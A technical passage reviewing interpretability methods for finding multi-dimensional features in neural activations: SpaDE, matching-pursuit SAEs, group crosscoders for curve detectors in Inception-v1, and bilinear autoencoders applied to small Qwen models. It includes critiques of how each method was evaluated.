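Hindupur and colleagues first tested the SAEs on clusters of points in two dimensions. They gave each latent an F1 score for how well its activity matched a cluster. A score of 1 means the latent is active on every point in the cluster and nowhere else. For a cluster that a straight line could separate from the others, the best ReLU and JumpReLU latents scored 1. For a cluster that no straight line could separate, they never scored above 0.5. SpaDE's best latents scored 1 on both, although SpaDE sometimes split a single cluster.

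The next data set had five clusters with between 6 and 126 dimensions. TopK SAEs explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k was larger than the cluster's dimension. The six-dimensional cluster, for example, needed a k of 8. The other SAEs used more latents for clusters with more dimensions. With one choice of settings, the number of active latents in SpaDE nearly equalled each cluster's dimension.

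They also used activations from two trained networks. One was a two-layer transformer they had trained on sentences from an artificial grammar, where SpaDE had a latent with a perfect score for each part of speech. The other was the image model DINOv2, shown pictures from ten classes. SpaDE again had the best latents for individual classes, with perfect scores for a few.

These tests favour a method that assigns latents to separate clusters, because the researchers studied only concepts that exclude each other. A language model represents many features at once. Suppose SpaDE has one prototype for each day and each month, on two perpendicular rings of radius 1, and c is again 2. If only Monday is present, its latent has a value of 1. If January is also present, the latents for Monday and January have values of 0.5 each, because all values must add up to 1. The reconstruction then has the right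 direction but only half the right length. Training could find a better solution, but the tests don't show how well SpaDE works with superposition.

### Choosing atoms one at a time

An ordinary encoder chooses all active latents at once. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, replace it with matching pursuit, an older algorithm that picks atoms one after another. Their MP-SAE starts with the activation x as the residual, the part still to be explained, and repeats three steps:

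- Find the atom with the largest dot product with the residual.
- Add this dot product to the atom's latent value.
- Subtract the atom's contribution from the residual.

Suppose eight atoms are spaced 45 degrees apart on a unit circle, starting at 0 degrees, and the point to reconstruct is at 30 degrees. The atom at 45 degrees matches best, with a dot product of 0.97. Subtracting its contribution leaves a remainder of length 0.26 that points towards −45 degrees, where there is another atom, so the second step completes the reconstruction. A method that ranked atoms only by their dot products with the original point would have chosen the atoms at 45 and 0 degrees, which are largely redundant.

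The number of steps acts much like k in a TopK SAE, so tiling a circle more finely has no benefit once two steps are available.

Costa and colleagues focused more on hierarchies than on rings. They call a set of atoms conditionally orthogonal if atoms at different levels of a hierarchy are perpendicular but atoms at the same level may overlap. A cone of weekdays has a similar structure. If the dictionary has one atom for the direction that all the days share and four atoms in the plane of the ring, matching pursuit can rebuild any day in three steps.

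After each step, the residual is exactly perpendicular to the atom just chosen. Costa and colleagues observed that it was usually nearly perpendicular to earlier atoms too, though this isn't guaranteed. Later latent values depend on earlier choices, so no single linear map computes them. This step-by-step process resembles how recurrent networks remove tokens one at a time from an onion code.

On synthetic data with a known hierarchy, the researchers compared the similarities between learned atoms with those between the true atoms. They report that only MP-SAE preserved the structure both within and across levels. They also applied it to DINOv2 and to CLIP, which represents images and text in a shared space. In CLIP, they found features common to images and text. After training, users can change the number of steps MP-SAE takes, and each step can only reduce the reconstruction error. TopK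 SAEs often get worse when k changes after training.

Each latent in an MP-SAE still has one direction. The method makes it easier for a few latents to span a feature's subspace, but it doesn't record that they represent the same feature.

### Rotated images and curve detectors

For some features, researchers can produce every value by changing the input in a known way, such as rotating a picture of a curve to get every orientation. Inception-v1 has neurons that each detect curves in a narrow range of orientations, which earlier researchers had studied in detail. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained SAEs on this network and found latents that closely matched the known neurons. Other latents responded to orientations for which no neuron was known.

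An ordinary SAE represents these curve detectors as separate latents. Gorton (2024), in *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, built the relation between orientations into the dictionary. A group crosscoder takes the network's activation at one point in an image and predicts the activation at the corresponding point in 32 versions of that image (16 rotations in steps of 22.5 degrees and their mirror images). "Group" here has its mathematical meaning, a set of transformations that can be combined and undone.

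The encoder is an ordinary ReLU encoder, but each latent's decoder vector has 32 blocks, one per version of the image. For a curve detector, the blocks describe how the network's representation changes as the curve turns. Rotating the image corresponds to shifting the blocks in a circle. To compare two latents, Gorton tries all 32 rearrangements of one vector and keeps the highest cosine similarity:

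similarity(i, j) = max over g of cos(fᵢ, g fⱼ)

Two detectors for the same kind of curve in different orientations then count as similar, even if their original directions are far apart.

Gorton trained a group crosscoder on one layer of Inception-v1. In a two-dimensional map of the latents based on their similarity, they formed clusters that largely matched families of features known from earlier work, such as curves and lines. An ordinary SAE gave less distinct clusters. Comparing a latent's blocks across rotations also revealed its feature's symmetry. A curve detector's blocks matched again only after a full turn, while a line detector's matched after half a turn, because a line looks the same upside down.

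The evidence consists mostly of plots, so it is hard to say how much better the families are. Each latent still has a single value and responds to one orientation, and researchers find the family only by comparing latents afterwards. They also need to know the transformation in advance. For weekdays, they could replace Monday with Tuesday in each text and record the new activation, but then they would be assuming the cycle that the dictionary was supposed to reveal. Gorton suggests extending the method to other transformations, such as changes of size or colour, and to other types of data.

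### Latents that multiply coordinates

A bilinear autoencoder needs no such transformation. Dooms and Gauderis (2025), in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, replace the single dot product in an ordinary latent with a product of two, (l·x)(r·x). If both directions are the same vector v, the latent measures the squared reading (v·x)². Adding the squared readings along two perpendicular directions gives

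(v₁·x)² + (v₂·x)²

which is the squared distance from the origin within their plane. This is the squared length of a two-latent group. It has the same value at every angle on a circle, so one latent can respond equally to all seven days.

The autoencoder reconstructs the table of all products of two coordinates, written xxᵀ, instead of x itself. For x = (2, 1), the table has the rows (4, 2) and (2, 1). Each latent has a matrix Wᵢ of the same size, and the latent values and reconstruction are

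zᵢ = xᵀWᵢx

X̂ = Σ zᵢWᵢ

An activation with 1,024 entries has about a million such products. Dooms and Gauderis avoid writing them out by computing the loss from the latent values and the overlaps between the matrices.

The matrix also shows which subspace a latent depends on. The matrix's eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues are the directions that affect the latent most, and researchers can compute them from the weights without running any text through the model. They can then project activations onto these directions to see what shape the activations form.

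In *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026) build each "composite" latent from a few simpler products. Their main autoencoder has 8,192 latents and 16,384 products. Training keeps only 0.1% of the connections between them, an average of 16 products per latent, but some latents can have many more than others. The number of dimensions can therefore differ between features without researchers setting it for each one, though they still have to choose the total number of connections.

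The sparsity penalty divides the sum of a latent's absolute values over a batch by the Euclidean length of the same values. This ratio is low when a few inputs dominate, and shrinking all the values by the same factor doesn't change it. Unlike a TopK SAE, the penalty doesn't force any latent to be exactly zero.

### What one bilinear latent leaves out

A latent that responds equally to all seven days can't show which day is present. For a point at angle θ on a circle of radius 1, the table of products has the rows

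½(1 + cos 2θ, sin 2θ)

½(sin 2θ, 1 − cos 2θ)

One latent for the whole plane can reconstruct only the parts of the table that don't depend on θ, which leaves half of the table's squared size unexplained. Two more latents, with values proportional to cos 2θ and sin 2θ, would reconstruct the rest. All three latents have the same values at opposite points on the circle, so they can't be used to distinguish those points. The whole autoencoder has the same limit, since x and −x have the same table of products.

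Dooms and colleagues write that a single two-dimensional latent can capture a circle under Bhalla and colleagues' definition. The latent can identify the circle's plane, but that definition also requires the latents to rebuild each point. To recover the day, one has to project the original activation onto the plane.

Their claim that squared latents are far more selective than linear ones also needs qualifying, because it compares the two at the same threshold. They prove that, for random directions in 1,024 dimensions, a squared reading exceeds 0.5 about 10⁵⁶ times less often than an ordinary reading. But a squared reading of 0.5 corresponds to an ordinary reading of 0.71, and a ReLU latent with that higher threshold would be about as selective.

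### Shapes found in small language models

Dooms and Gauderis trained their autoencoders on layer 18 of Qwen3-0.6B. They looked for sets of latents that interacted strongly, combined the top ten in each set and inspected about 50 of the resulting subspaces. Most concepts looked linear, but roughly half of the subspaces showed some further structure. In one, the first digits of years formed a circle whose centre was not at zero. These results don't show how common such shapes are, because the search selected for interacting latents and the researchers then chose the most interesting examples to present.

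The researchers show their first few latents as a less selective sample, and one of these clearly merges two concepts. One side of its subspace responds to words like "world" and "global", and the other to "believe" and "think". The researchers suspect that the two concepts have no deeper connection.

Dooms and colleagues repeated the work on Qwen3.5-0.8B with three types of latents. Atomic latents each use one squared direction, composite latents combine a few products, and quadratic latents can combine any number of them. Quadratic latents had the lowest reconstruction error and atomic latents the highest, and the order was similar in small Gemma and Llama models.

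The researchers take this as evidence that multi-dimensional shapes are common. However, every set of atomic latents is also a possible set of composite latents, and every set of composite latents is also a possible set of quadratic latents. The more flexible latents should therefore give a lower error even if most features are one-dimensional.

Five dimensions captured most composite latents well, while quadratic latents usually spread over many more. So the number of dimensions in a latent depends heavily on the limit the researchers set, and it doesn't show how many dimensions the model's own features have. Some composite latents had several dimensions but no ring or curve. For instance, one for references to the USA contained separate small clusters for the parts of "U.S.". Others connected related meanings, such as one in which "drug" lay between coffee, smoking and alcohol.

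Subspaces like these are also hard to label. The label "days of the week" would describe what activates a group but omit the order of the days, which is why they share a plane. Dooms and colleagues provide an interactive viewer with a three-dimensional plot for each of the 8,192 latents. The 20 most important latents also have short labels, which Claude wrote from the texts on which they are most active, but nobody has evaluated these labels.

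Autoencoders that differed only in their sparsity penalty agreed on 15% to 50% of their individual latents by the researchers' measure. When the penalties were similar, they agreed on more than 90% of the structure that the latents reconstructed together. Some overall agreement is expected between autoencoders that reconstruct the same data, as with the SAEs that Bhalla and colleagues compared, so the high score doesn't show that they found the same feature manifolds.

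Nobody has yet tested whether changing an activation within one of these subspaces changes the language model's output in the way the subspace's shape suggests. Dooms and colleagues call such interventions the most promising next step.

### Comparisons with ordinary sparse autoencoders

None of these methods has outperformed an ordinary SAE on language-model activations in a fair comparison. The results for SpaDE, MP-SAEs and group crosscoders come from synthetic data, a small transformer trained on an artificial grammar, and models that process images. Only the bilinear autoencoders have results for pretrained language models.

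Bilinear autoencoders reconstructed the table of products better than TopK SAEs in most layers of these models. To make the comparison, the researchers had to convert the SAE's error in x into an error in xxᵀ. If x and its reconstruction both have length 1 and the squared distance between them is s, the squared error in the table is

2s − s²/2

This conversion turns an error of 0.1 into 0.195. Dooms and Gauderis called their uncorrected comparison unfair because it left the conversion out, and Dooms and colleagues used an exact version of it.

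The conversion puts both errors on the same scale, but the comparison uses the bilinear autoencoder's training objective, reconstructing xxᵀ, while the SAE was trained to reconstruct x. The comparison also doesn't match the two models for sparsity. The TopK SAEs used 32 or 50 latents per input, while bilinear latents are rarely exactly zero. When Dooms and Gauderis applied a TopK limit to bilinear latents, the model needed more than 500 active latents to compete with their other bilinear autoencoders.

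One also can't put the bilinear reconstruction straight back into the language model, which Gao and colleagues did with their SAE's reconstruction. The reconstructed table usually doesn't correspond to any single activation, and even a perfect table leaves the sign of x unknown. So the results can't show how much of the information needed for the model's predictions survives.

A fairer test would use the same layer and training text for both methods and measure how well the language model predicts text from each reconstruction. It would also equalise the amount of information each method can encode. Sixteen active groups of two contain as many numbers as 32 ordinary latents, but specifying which 16 groups are active takes less information than specifying which 32 latents are active. Counting each group as one latent would give the grouped dictionary twice as many numbers at the same apparent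 sparsity.
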